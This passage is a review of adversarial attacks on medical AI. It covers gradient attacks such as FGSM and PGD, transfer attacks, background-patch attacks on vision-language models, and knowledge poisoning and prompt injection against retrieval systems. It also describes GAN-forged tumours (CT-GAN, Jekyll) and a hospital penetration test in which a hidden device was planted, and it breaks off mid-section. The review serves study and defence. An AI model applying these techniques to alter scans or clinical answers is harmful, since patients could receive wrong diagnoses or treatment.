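# Adversarial manipulation of images, sensor data and knowledge sources in medical AI, and the defences against it

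## What inputs can be manipulated, and who would do it?

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that turns patient data into a diagnosis, risk score, dose, alarm or advice. Most of it uses machine-learning models, which learn from past examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Hospitals and companies use these models to read retinal photographs, X-rays and biopsies, to monitor heart rhythms and blood sugar, and to answer questions in plain language. A person who alters the scan, signal or document that a model receives can change its output without touching the model itself.

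An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose, often invisibly, so that a model gives a wrong output. For a model *f* and an image *x*, the attacker searches for a change *δ* such that *f* gives the wrong answer on *x* + *δ*, while no entry of *δ* is larger than a limit *ε*. This limit, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, for instance to any one pixel. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, trace the formal study of such inputs to 2004, when researchers looked at how spammers get past spam filters. They stress that an optimisation procedure computes the change to an image, so it is not random noise and has almost no chance of arising by accident.

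A white-box attack requires knowledge of the model's internal parameters. Without it, an attacker must make a black-box attack, often by sending the model inputs and observing its outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats white-box attacks mainly as worst-case tests and black-box attacks as more practical. A black-box attacker can also build an attack on a substitute model and try it on the real one. If it succeeds there, the attack is said to transfer. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. Studies define this rate differently, so their results are often not comparable.

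### Three routes from the patient to a decision

**Scans.** A scanner, camera or microscope captures an image and saves it as a file. Radiology files use DICOM, the standard format for medical images, which stores the pixels with the patient's identity and the scanner settings. The scanner sends the file across the hospital network to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores and distributes images. The model receives a copy and returns a score or a marked-up image, and a clinician opens the scan and the result at a workstation.

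An attacker could alter an image at nearly every step: on the scanner's own computer, on the network, in the archive, or in the software that prepares the image for the model. A change in the archive reaches both the model and the clinician, but a change between the archive and the model reaches only the model, so the clinician sees the clean original. An attacker could also act before any file exists. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical eye doctor who sticks a specially computed patch on the camera lens so that a model reads every patient as diseased. Checking whether the file has changed since capture would not detect this.

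**Signals.** A sensor on or under the skin measures glucose, heart rhythm or movement and sends the readings by radio to a phone or dedicated receiver. An app cleans the signal and sends it to a model on the device or a remote server. The model's output may be a line on a chart, an alarm, or a command to an insulin pump. An attacker can disturb the sensor, put it on another person, forge or replay messages on the wireless link, or take over the phone. If the output goes straight to a pump, the dose changes without anyone checking each reading first.

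**Documents.** Many medical products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model, a system that generates text, answers from documents fetched for each question. When a clinician or patient types a question, a component called the retriever searches a collection (guidelines, journal abstracts, web pages, the patient's own record) for the passages that best match it. The software adds those passages to the model's input alongside the question, and the model writes its answer. A clinical agent is a language model connected to tools, such as record search or ordering, that takes several steps towards a clinical task.

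One attack on this route is knowledge poisoning, which means planting false or misleading items in the collection so that the retriever fetches them and the model repeats them. Another is prompt injection, which means placing text in the model's input that the model follows as an instruction, against the intent of its operator or user. This works because the model receives instructions and documents as one stream of text. Malware in a browser could also change the question a user sends or the answer that comes back. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, so it is open to attacks through both this route and the scans.

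### Neighbouring problems

All of these attacks act on a finished model while it is in use. Poisoning of training data happens earlier and changes the model itself. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi (2026) reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough, whatever the size of the training set, typically with success rates of 60% or more. Abtahi describes the paper's eight healthcare scenarios as projections, and considers insiders with routine access to data collection, such as radiology technicians and research coordinators. Knowledge poisoning does not change the model, so deleting the planted document removes the source of the false answer. Backdoor attacks involve both training and use, since the attacker first trains the model to react to a hidden pattern and later adds that pattern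 to an input.

Data theft is a different harm, because the thief wants patient records or details of the model and has no need to change any output. Accidental error can look exactly like an attack to the patient, since a blurred scan or an outdated guideline may produce the same wrong answer, but Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their taxonomy. The distinction matters in practice because an attacker chooses the patient, the moment and the direction of the error, whereas accidents are untargeted. A hospital can therefore learn very little from a model's average accuracy about how it will perform under deliberate attack.

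### Access and motive

*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 101 articles on the security of healthcare AI, sorts attackers by who they are and what they can access. The table follows the survey for patients, practitioners, insurers and intruders. The last two rows add attacker positions made possible by web retrieval and personal devices.

| Attacker | What the attacker can alter | Likely motive |
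|---|---|---|
| Patient | Own photographs, wearable readings, symptom reports and messages | Hiding a stigmatised condition; a higher place on a surgery waiting list |
| Insider (clinician, technician, trial staff) | Images, notes and billing codes before anyone else sees them | Payment for unneeded treatment; a favourable trial result |
| Insurer or similar organisation | Little, unless it handles the data or has help from another attacker | Fewer or smaller payments |
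| Network intruder | Archives, servers and links, through known weaknesses in old systems | Ransom, theft, sabotage |
| Web publisher | Any page that a retriever may fetch | Sales, ideology, mischief |
| Controller of a compromised phone or browser | Readings, questions and answers in transit | Harm to, or profit from, a particular person |

Those with the strongest motive to manipulate a model do not necessarily have the most access to it. Chang and colleagues suggest that insurers may have the largest financial interest in a model's output, but insurers usually have limited access to the model and would need a partner. Practitioners generally cannot see inside the model, but they can query it and control its inputs, which is all that a black-box attack requires. The web publisher needs no access to the hospital.

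The research covers these positions unevenly. In the same survey, 41.1% of the security work concerned diagnosis from images and about 2% concerned predicting disease risk, so a lack of published attacks on a type of system is only weak evidence that it is safe.

### The argument that medicine is unusually exposed

The best-known case for taking these attacks seriously comes from a 2018 paper by Finlayson and colleagues, who fooled three medical image classifiers and then asked who would want to do so in practice. They begin with financial motives. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one study put fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Payment often depends on diagnostic codes, and some providers "upcode", choosing codes that pay more than the case justifies. Insurers respond with software and demands for proof. Finlayson and colleagues thought it nearly inevitable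 that insurers would come to require an algorithm's confirmation of certain diagnoses, so anyone able to manipulate the algorithm could influence payment. They cite a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. If an insurer ran every mole photograph through a cancer classifier before paying, such a doctor could add adversarial noise to borderline images to keep getting paid for unnecessary procedures.

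Drug trials create the other large financial incentive for manipulation. Median revenue for a new cancer drug reaches $1.67 billion within four years of approval, according to one cited estimate. If regulators let an algorithm measure tumour size, a sponsor could slightly alter the images to favour its drug.

The remaining premises concern the opportunity to attack. Specialists disagree about many images, so an expert reviewer may not be able to say that the result for a manipulated borderline case is wrong. Medical images have standard positions and exposures, so the attacker doesn't have to deal with the changing light and angles that make attacks on self-driving cars harder. Developers tend to fine-tune the same few published network designs, which should make an attack built against one model more likely to work on others. Record systems have no common way to verify that a message is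 authentic. Hospitals also update slowly. In 2013 most still used a disease-coding scheme published in 1978, although its successor had been out since 1990.

### What an attacker gains over ordinary fraud

Even if every premise in that list is true, the attack could still be a poor choice for a fraudster, because the alternatives are cheap.

In June 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against 455 people over more than $6.5 billion in alleged false claims. Most of the schemes in the U.S. Department of Labor, Office of Inspector General's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (2026) are simple and need no manipulated images, such as billing for catheters that nobody delivered, paying kickbacks for unnecessary skin grafts, and claiming 500 or more hours of therapy a day at one clinic. One case is closer to an adversarial attack. A hospice owner allegedly enrolled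 patients who were not dying, and he feared that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would notice how many of them left hospice alive. He allegedly paid a funeral-home employee $1,000 to $3,000 per person for the details of people who had just died, then billed for a few days of care for each. This had the same purpose as an adaptive attack, because he had worked out what Medicare measured and used forged paperwork to bring his figures back into line.

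Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues reported in 2019 that no cutting-edge adversarial attack had yet been found in healthcare. They write that fraudsters trying to fool a mole classifier would probably first submit photographs of other people's moles. Perturbing an image would become worth the trouble only if insurers checked that it belonged to the right patient. Insurers could do this because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs can identify a person almost as a fingerprint does, and a perturbed image keeps those identifying features. Pixel attacks therefore make sense in billing only when the algorithm's output affects payment, an identity check prevents image swapping, and the attacker can alter the file before the algorithm reads it.

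In January 2026 Medicare launched WISeR, a programme in six states in which private companies use AI to review requests for approval before treatment. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, the companies can receive a share of the savings from denied services, which gives the payer's side a financial interest in the output too. The digital-rights group EFF, which is suing for the programme's records, notes that outsiders know little about the software, so it is hard to judge whether an altered image would change its output. Medicare says that a clinician must review all denials, but this would not catch a provider who manipulated a request and got it approved.

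The incentive argument applies better to billing codes and notes than to images. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe advice on the Endocrine Society's website not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, since insurers tend to reject the combination, but to bill for component conditions such as hypertension. Every code is true, but the selection is made to suit the insurer's system. There is no cheaper fraud to choose instead, because this practice costs nothing and may not be fraud. Hospitals and insurers now both use software in this exchange. Axios' *Future of Health Care* quotes a description of an "AI arms race" between hospitals' billing tools and insurers' countermeasures, and The Daily Record's *Insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle over charges* (2026) reports that the hospital chain HCA expects AI to save it about $400 million this year.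 Whether the tools inflate bills is in dispute. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls that claim unsubstantiated and points to an ageing population, though the association is not a neutral source.

The premise about trials has held up less well so far. In December 2025 the US drug regulator qualified its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH, which scores liver biopsies in trials for a fatty-liver disease. Pathologists review the whole slide and accept or reject each score, so the algorithm does not decide the endpoint alone (FDA, 2025). Blinding is another obstacle, which the 2018 argument does not address. In a blinded, placebo-controlled trial, adding noise to every post-treatment image would make both groups appear to improve. To favour the drug, the attacker would have to know who received it, and anyone who knew that would have simpler ways to cheat.

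FDA cites variable scoring by experts as a reason for the tool, which supports the premise that ground truth is disputed. But where experts disagree, a dishonest doctor can report whichever reading pays more. The doctor gains from perturbing the input only where the model's reading has replaced the doctor's own.

Standardisation also exists. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology*, the European regulator's review of the same tool, limits it to slides from one scanner model. This makes an attack easier but doesn't give anyone a motive for one.

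Slow software updates help every intruder, but most have a more direct use for them than altering scans. Chang and colleagues note that criminals exploit weaknesses in PACS and in hospital computers that still run Windows XP to deploy ransomware. Locking the archive brings in money. An intruder would gain from altering one patient's scan only if the aim were to hurt that patient, discredit the hospital or support a false insurance claim, and would then have reason to put effort into avoiding detection.

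To plant a false medical claim in text that a retriever may find, an attacker needs only a web page or a line in a record, with no optimisation or break-in. One page can reach everyone whose question retrieves it. Finlayson's argument predates the use of language models in clinics. Its weakest point is the effort an attack takes compared with ordinary fraud, but this is much less of a weakness when the attack uses text.

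## How can an invisible change to an image alter a diagnosis?

An attacker can alter a scan so that a model misreads it but a person notices no change. This takes some calculus but little computation, because the attacker reuses the procedure that developers use to train the model.

### Following the slope

During training, a developer gives a network with parameters *θ*, often millions of numbers, an image *x* and its correct label *y*. The developer then computes the loss *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*), a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, works out how it would change if each parameter moved slightly, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. An attacker keeps *θ* fixed and works out how the loss would change if each pixel moved slightly. This gives a list of slopes, one per pixel, called the gradient and written ∇ₓ*L*.

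Let *g*ᵢ be the slope for pixel *i* and *δ*ᵢ the change that the attacker makes to it. For small changes the loss grows by roughly the sum of all the products *g*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ. The perturbation budget allows each pixel to move by at most *ε*, so no pixel can add more than *ε*|*g*ᵢ|, and it adds exactly that much if it moves by the full *ε* in the direction of its slope. The attacker therefore needs only the sign of each slope. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

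*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

Here *x*′ is the altered image, and "sign" turns every positive slope into +1 and every negative one into −1. The attacker must also keep each pixel within the range the file format allows, 0 to 255 for an 8-bit image, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. To get a specific wrong diagnosis, the attacker replaces *y* with that diagnosis and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

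### Fifty thousand tiny pushes

In a simple example, a linear classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results with a constant to get a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability of disease, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The image is a greyscale picture of 224 × 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the patient's score is −1.0, which gives a 27% probability of disease.

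The attacker now brightens each pixel that has a positive weight by 1/255 and darkens the others by the same amount. This change is one step on the 0–255 scale, too small to see. Each pixel changes the score by only about 0.00004, but every change raises it, so the total increase is 50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 1.97. The score rises from −1.0 to 0.97 and the probability of disease from 27% to 72%.

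If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes to the score would cancel out. The score would typically move by √50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.009, and the probability by less than a fifth of a percentage point. The aimed change is therefore 224 times as strong as random noise of the same size. This ratio increases with image size because, if the weights stay the same size, the aimed effect grows with the number of pixels and the random effect only with the square root of that number.

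Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this. A deep network built from simple units can be linear in patches, with a different slope in each, and in the paper's tests an image and its FGSM version lay in different patches. The slope also changed more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The worked case therefore shows how thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

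If the slope changes along the way, it pays to measure it again. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this by taking many small steps:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

The subscript *t* counts the steps, starting from the original image, and *α* is the size of one step. After each step, "clip" keeps every pixel within *ε* of its original value. The final change stays within the same limit as in FGSM, but the attacker follows the curve of the loss over several steps instead of moving in one straight line.

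### The 2018 experiments on eyes, lungs and skin

Finlayson and colleagues tested PGD on three classifiers that they built to resemble the best published systems of the time. One detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one detected a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. All three started from ResNet-50, a published network that had been pretrained (already trained) on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The researchers then trained the classifiers further on public medical images, holding back 12 to 15% of the data for testing.

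The researchers ran 20 PGD steps with *ε* = 0.02, which is about 3 to 5 grey levels out of 255, depending on how the software scales the pixels. The white-box attacks used the victim model's gradient. For the black-box attacks, they trained a separate model of the same design, used it to compute the changes, and passed the altered images to the victim model.

They also computed adversarial patches, which are plainly visible, sticker-like squares optimised over many images, positions and rotations to work on any picture. As a control, they instead pasted in a piece of the ordinary image that the model had most confidently assigned to the target class. The table gives the share of test images that each model still classified correctly.

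| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch of ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Under white-box PGD, the models were wrong on every image with an average confidence of 100%, so a rule that sent low-confidence results to a human would have caught none of the errors. The control shows that covering part of the image explains only a little of the computed patches' effect. On skin images, the patch did far more damage than invisible noise when the attacker didn't have the target model's parameters.

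These networks were from 2018, had no defences, and each performed a single task. The researchers themselves judged that the PGD images looked unchanged. Their black-box attacker also had a large advantage because the substitute model shared the target model's design and pretraining.

### Are medical models more fragile?

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, concluded that medical models can be more vulnerable than models for everyday photographs. In white-box tests, attacks on medical models came close to their maximum effect with much smaller perturbations. In terms of the derivation above, the loss climbs more steeply around a medical image, so the same *ε* increases it more.

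Two things may explain why small changes to a medical image can shift a network's output so sharply. Developers take a network designed to sort thousands of kinds of everyday object and retrain it on a narrow question about one organ, so it has far more capacity than the task needs. Medical images also contain a lot of fine texture outside the lesion, and a network that responds to that texture gives an attacker more pixels to exploit. However, Ma and colleagues found that simple detectors could tell altered medical images from clean ones almost perfectly.

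The claim that medical systems are especially fragile is weaker when the attacker cannot see the model's parameters. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) found that the noise in black-box attacks often became visible before it reached its full effect. They inferred that medical systems may not be very easy to attack under realistic conditions, and that comparisons between fields are difficult because the same numerical change can be invisible in a retinal photograph but visible on an X-ray.

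### What makes an attack transfer

Bortsova and colleagues then asked what a black-box attacker's substitute model must have in common with the target. They trained many versions of two network designs (Inception-v3 and Densenet-121) on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph-node tissue, and attacked one version with adversarial images computed using another. They set *ε* to about 2.5 grey levels out of 255, the largest value that still looked subtle to them in all three kinds of image.

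In a check that closely matches the random-signs calculation, they shuffled each computed perturbation so that the same changes landed on the wrong pixels. On retinal images, FGSM noise lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.44, while the shuffled noise lowered it only to 0.85. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. A model scores 1 if it ranks every such pair correctly, 0.5 if it guesses, and 0 if it ranks every pair the wrong way round.

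The next table gives the AUC after attack, averaged over FGSM and PGD. Lower figures mean better transfer.

| Target model | Attacker's substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pretrained | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Not pretrained | Same design, same training data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Not pretrained | Same design, other patients' data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
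| Not pretrained | Different design, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Not pretrained | Different design, half as much data from other patients | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Pretrained | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained | Pretrained, same design and data | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pretrained | Pretrained, different design, same data | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Pretrained | Not pretrained, same design and data | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

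Shared pretraining had the largest effect on retinal images. Attacks built on a pretrained substitute completely reversed the target's ranking, while those built on a substitute without pretraining left its AUC at 0.80. When the two models were both pretrained but had different designs, the attack still lowered the AUC to 0.24. The pattern was the opposite on lymph-node slides, where pretraining hadn't improved accuracy. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks keep some of the features they learned from everyday photographs, so their boundaries between healthy and diseased images are similar. An image altered to cross one model's boundary would then tend to cross the other's too.

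The attack also weakened when the substitute model was trained on different patients from the target model, even though the two sets of patients came from the same source and were about the same size. A hospital's private images would presumably differ more from the attacker's training data. Earlier black-box studies of medical imaging, including the 2018 experiments, all let the attacker train on the target's own data, so their success rates apply to an attacker who has a near-copy of the system.

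Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to rely less on standard networks and public data and to publish fewer design details. But giving up pretraining would have lowered the retinal model's AUC on unattacked images by eight points. With only a tenth of the training data, the AUC was 0.61 without pretraining and 0.88 with it. For a clinic that has never been attacked, this loss of performance outweighs the added security unless people have a reason to cheat the system.

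### Vision-language models

A vision-language model writes sentences, so the attacker no longer has a single disease score to raise or lower. But the model still starts by turning the image into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its content. An attacker can change the pixels until the embeddings resemble those of something else. The parts of commercial models that produce embeddings are secret, but attackers can use public ones as substitutes, such as CLIP, which matches pictures with captions.

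*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, April 2026) introduces MedFocusLeak, an attack built on this principle. First, a language model produces a false but believable finding by changing a few words of the true one, such as "left" to "right" or "mild" to "moderate". The attacker prints this text on a blank white image and refines text and image together into a target embedding. A segmentation program then outlines the region that matters for the diagnosis. The attacker leaves that region untouched and adds noise only to the ten largest square patches of background.

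The attacker adjusts the patches over 300 steps like those of PGD, so that random crops of the scan resemble the target in four versions of CLIP. A second term in the loss measures how the model divides its attention, the weight it gives each part of the image when it produces text. The attacker tries to shift that weight from the lesion to the doctored background. Removing the second term lowered the attack's score against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.46 to 0.27.

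Ghosh and colleagues obtained that score by having another language model compare the victim's answer to the clean scan with its answer to the altered one and rate the change from 0 to 1. The judge was meant to give 0.2 to 0.3 if the clinical meaning had not changed, 0.4 to 0.6 for a minor or ambiguous change, and 0.7 or more for a definite change in a diagnostic detail. Even an unchanged diagnosis should therefore score above zero, and a score of 0.5 does not mean that half the diagnoses were wrong. The judge also did not need to know the true diagnosis, so a change that corrected a mistake could receive a high score.

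They tested six models on 1,000 images. Two open general-purpose models, InternVL and Qwen2.5-VL, scored between 0.71 and 0.87 depending on the type of scan. GPT-5 scored 0.46 to 0.51, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.43 to 0.52, and MedVLM-R1, a small medical model trained to reason in steps, 0.35 to 0.44. Another medical model, BioMedLlama-Vision, ranged from 0.29 on mammograms to 0.93 on MRI. (These ranges exclude the ultrasound scores for GPT-5 and BioMedLlama-Vision, which are labelled "predicted" without explanation.) The commercial models' averages fall in the "ambiguous" band, but some individual cases were serious, including an altered brain MRI whose reading changed from a possible tumour to a normal scan.

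Ghosh and colleagues take the lower scores of Gemini and MedVLM-R1 as a sign that reasoning models resist such attacks better. This is a guess, because they tested so few models and those models differ in much besides reasoning. Similarity to the substitute models may matter at least as much. When the researchers dropped one of the four CLIP versions, the score against Gemini fell to 0.04, which fits the results for pretrained classifiers. Both commercial models now have newer versions, and the scores may not carry over to them.

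The attack is also more visible than claimed. It allows changes of up to 16 grey levels out of 255, about six times what Bortsova and colleagues considered subtle. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, compared altered images with the originals and gave them an average of 3.5 out of 5 for image quality, where 3 means noticeable changes in a scan that is still readable and 5 means no visible difference. They rated the misleading text 3.94 out of 5 for potential harm. Lowering the limit to 4 grey levels makes the changes harder to see but also weakens the attack, and the score against Gemini dropped to 0.33, close to the band for a failed attack.

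Ghosh and colleagues tested their attack against simple defences, adding random noise to the incoming image and passing it through ComDefend, a program that compresses and rebuilds it. They call the attack robust because it beat a rival method in both cases, but its score fell from about 0.75 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.68 to 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision. The defences therefore removed a good part of the effect, at least against an attacker who had not prepared for them.

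### Aiming at the lesion

By contrast, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, confined the noise to the lesion, reasoning that widespread changes outside it make medical attacks easy to detect. Their method outlines the lesion, and a separately trained network then generates the noise in a single pass. They trained that network to raise the classifier's loss, disturb the regions that most affect the classifier's decision, and preserve fine texture so that the skin or retina still looks natural.

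The LatAtk experiments targeted ordinary classifiers, not vision-language models. The researchers computed attacks on one of four network designs and tested them on the others. The classifiers gave wrong answers for 43% to 86% of the altered images when choosing among seven skin conditions, and for 78% to 93% when grading diabetic eye disease from retinal images. On skin images, the PGD attack run for comparison reached only 16% to 33%. On retinal images, older methods often did about as well as LatAtk. This is unsurprising given Bortsova and colleagues' finding that shared pretraining helps attackers most against retinal classifiers, since all four networks had the same ImageNet pretraining.

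These rates include images that the target would have misread anyway, because Li and colleagues required only that the substitute had read the clean image correctly. On the retinal set, the networks misread 13% to 18% of images without any attack. The limit on the size of the change is unclear, because the paper gives *ε* as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. On a 0–1 scale, 0.1 would be 25 grey levels, which someone reading the scan might well see. No clinician looked at the images, so the claim that the changes are hidden depends on a computed similarity score. Still, one attack worked from the background and the other from the lesion, which suggests that protecting a particular region of the scan would not be enough.

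### Getting the altered image to the model

Every one of these experiments began with the attacker already holding the picture.

| Test | What the attacker must be able to alter | What the attacker must have |
|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues, PGD | The digital file of each image | The model's parameters, or a similar model |
| Finlayson and colleagues, patch | The file, or in principle the camera lens | The same |
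| Bortsova and colleagues | The exact input to the network | A substitute model; no queries to the target |
| Ghosh and colleagues | The background pixels of the file | Public encoders; few or no queries |
| Li and colleagues | The lesion pixels of the file | A substitute trained on the same public data |

Finlayson and colleagues added their patches digitally and did not test one on a lens. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which reports a transfer attack on vision-language models and includes a medical case study, also covers only what an attacker can do after gaining the access needed to edit the scan.

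Bortsova and colleagues state that they feed the altered image directly into the network. Hospital software may crop, rescale or compress the image first, which can weaken a change computed for exact pixel values. Ghosh and colleagues apply random crops while optimising the change, which should help with this. However, a benchmark cannot show whether the change would still work after processing by a particular hospital's software.

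Whether the change needs to be invisible also depends on the point of entry. Someone who alters only the model's copy can add as much noise as the software accepts, since no clinician sees it. Someone who alters the archive has to avoid a clinician's notice, but with that much access could instead forge or erase a visible lesion, misleading both the clinician and the model. Tiny perturbations are most useful when the same file is given to a person and a model and the attacker wants them to disagree, as with the dermatologist in the insurance scenario.

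## Can findings be forged in scans, and who can tell?

An attacker who can edit a scan can add a convincing tumour, and the radiologist and the model will both report it without misreading the image. In *Jekyll*, Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues (2021) chose forgery over invisible noise because professionals still look at medical images and can see that a healthy patient's X-ray looks healthy even after noise is added.

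Forging a finding also requires less knowledge of the target model than crafting a small perturbation. The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters, a substitute model or queries to the target, because a realistic tumour should look like a tumour to any reader. Training a model to withstand small perturbations doesn't protect against forgery, because a model that reports the forged tumour is reading the image correctly.

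### Adding and removing lung cancer

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) forged findings in CT scans, which are stacks of cross-sectional X-ray images that form a three-dimensional picture of the body. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator produces fakes and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real images, so the generator has to produce increasingly realistic fakes.

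CT-GAN picks a spot in the lung, cuts out a cube 32 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) wide and blanks a smaller cube in the middle. Its generator fills the gap to fit the surrounding tissue. CT-GAN then rescales the result, adds noise to hide any blurring and pastes the cube back into the scan. Mirsky and colleagues trained one generator only on nodules 10 to 16 mm across, so it always fills the gap with a large nodule. They trained another on harmless specks under 3 mm, so it erases whatever was there. They used 888 freely available scans, and each network took 26 hours to train on one graphics card. The finished tool works in milliseconds without human help, so malware could run it between the scan and the diagnosis.

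Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 100 scans, 70 tampered and 30 authentic. In the first trial they diagnosed 80 scans without knowing about the attack: 30 with cancer added, 30 with cancer removed, ten healthy and ten with real cancer. Mirsky and colleagues then explained the attack and asked them to find the forgeries in 20 different scans, half of them tampered. They also tested a screening model that had won a $1 million lung-cancer competition in 2017. The table gives the share of tampered scans that each misdiagnosed.

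| Reader | Cancer added | Cancer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, before the warning | 99% | 94% |
| Radiologists, after the warning | 60% | 87% |
| Screening model | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The paper reports these figures inconsistently. Its results section puts success after the warning at 70% and 90%. The 60% and 87% figures correspond to 9 and 13 of 15 readings, from three readers and five scans of each kind. Adding five successes out of five against the screening model would give 14 and 18 of 20, or 70% and 90%, so the higher pair probably includes the model. According to the text, the model also misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was tampered with, but the detailed results show that it still found cancer in four patients after the removal. They also show that the radiologists missed 81 of 90 removals before the warning, which is 90%, not 94%.

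None of this changes the main result. On authentic scans, the radiologists recognised every healthy patient and made only one error in 30 readings of real cancer. They thought a third of the forged tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. After the warning, they also mistook some authentic findings for forgeries and had little confidence in their answers. The size of the warning's effect is less certain, because there were only 15 readings of each kind and the scans differed from those used before it.

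Mirsky and colleagues argue that more readers would probably not have changed the outcome, because their three agreed closely. But none of the three had more than seven years of experience, so their agreement doesn't show how a senior chest specialist would do.

The team also tried a cruder forgery, using software to paste ready-made tumours into ten healthy scans. One of the radiologists identified all ten, but also called three of ten authentic scans fake. The pasted tumours cut through airways and had mismatched noise. This radiologist had already noticed a telltale pattern in some of CT-GAN's forgeries, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the simpler method.

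To see whether an attacker could reach real scans, Mirsky and colleagues also carried out a penetration test (an authorised break-in) at a hospital. They waited at night until cleaners opened the doors, then hid a Raspberry Pi, a cheap pocket-sized computer, under a floor panel between the CT scanner's workstation and the PACS network. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could control it wirelessly from the waiting room. They then scanned a medical dummy. The scanner sent the images unencrypted to an internal web viewer, then sent them to the archive over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted but could still be read. The device also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff members within ten minutes.

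The reading trials used scans from a public research collection, so the study did not follow a forged scan through the hospital's network to a diagnosis. We can also learn little about today's hospital networks from one hospital in about 2019. But someone with a small computer and half a minute alone in that hospital's scanner room could get the access CT-GAN requires.

### Disease in the patient's own X-ray

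CT-GAN suits diseases that occupy one spot. An enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs changes much more of the image, so Jekyll translates the whole X-ray into a diseased version and is designed to preserve the anatomy that identifies the patient. It is trained on public images and needs only one medical image of the victim.

Mangaokar and colleagues checked the forged images with a disease classifier and an identity classifier. The disease classifier detected an enlarged heart in 83% of the X-rays meant to show one, fluid around the lungs in 96% of those meant to show it, and advanced diabetic eye disease in 100% of the forged retinal photographs. The identity classifier matched the forgeries to the right patient in 95%, 94% and 88% of cases, respectively.

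These identity scores matter for insurance fraud because a forgery that keeps the patient's own anatomy could get past both an identity check and a human reviewer. Jekyll can also produce intermediate stages of a disease, so a patient who returns for follow-up appears to be getting worse at a natural pace.

Three hospital physicians experienced with chest X-rays, none of them described as a radiologist, then judged images of enlarged hearts. The majority saw the disease in 80% of the forgeries and 88% of the real cases. When Mangaokar and colleagues asked them to tell real images from fake ones, their average accuracy was 50.3%, about the same as guessing. The researchers had made the task harder by choosing forgeries that a classifier rated as clearly diseased and by sharpening blurred corner marks that might have revealed the fakes.

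### X-rays with no patient behind them

Image generators can also produce an entire X-ray from a written description alone. Every bone and all the background noise must then look right, whereas local tampering leaves nearly all of the real picture unchanged. Results from tests on the two kinds of forgery are therefore not comparable.

In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, Tordjman and colleagues (2026) showed 17 radiologists from six countries 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. The first set contained 77 images of various body parts made with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 77 real ones. The second contained 55 chest X-rays made with RoentGen, which Stanford researchers built to generate chest X-rays, and 55 real ones.

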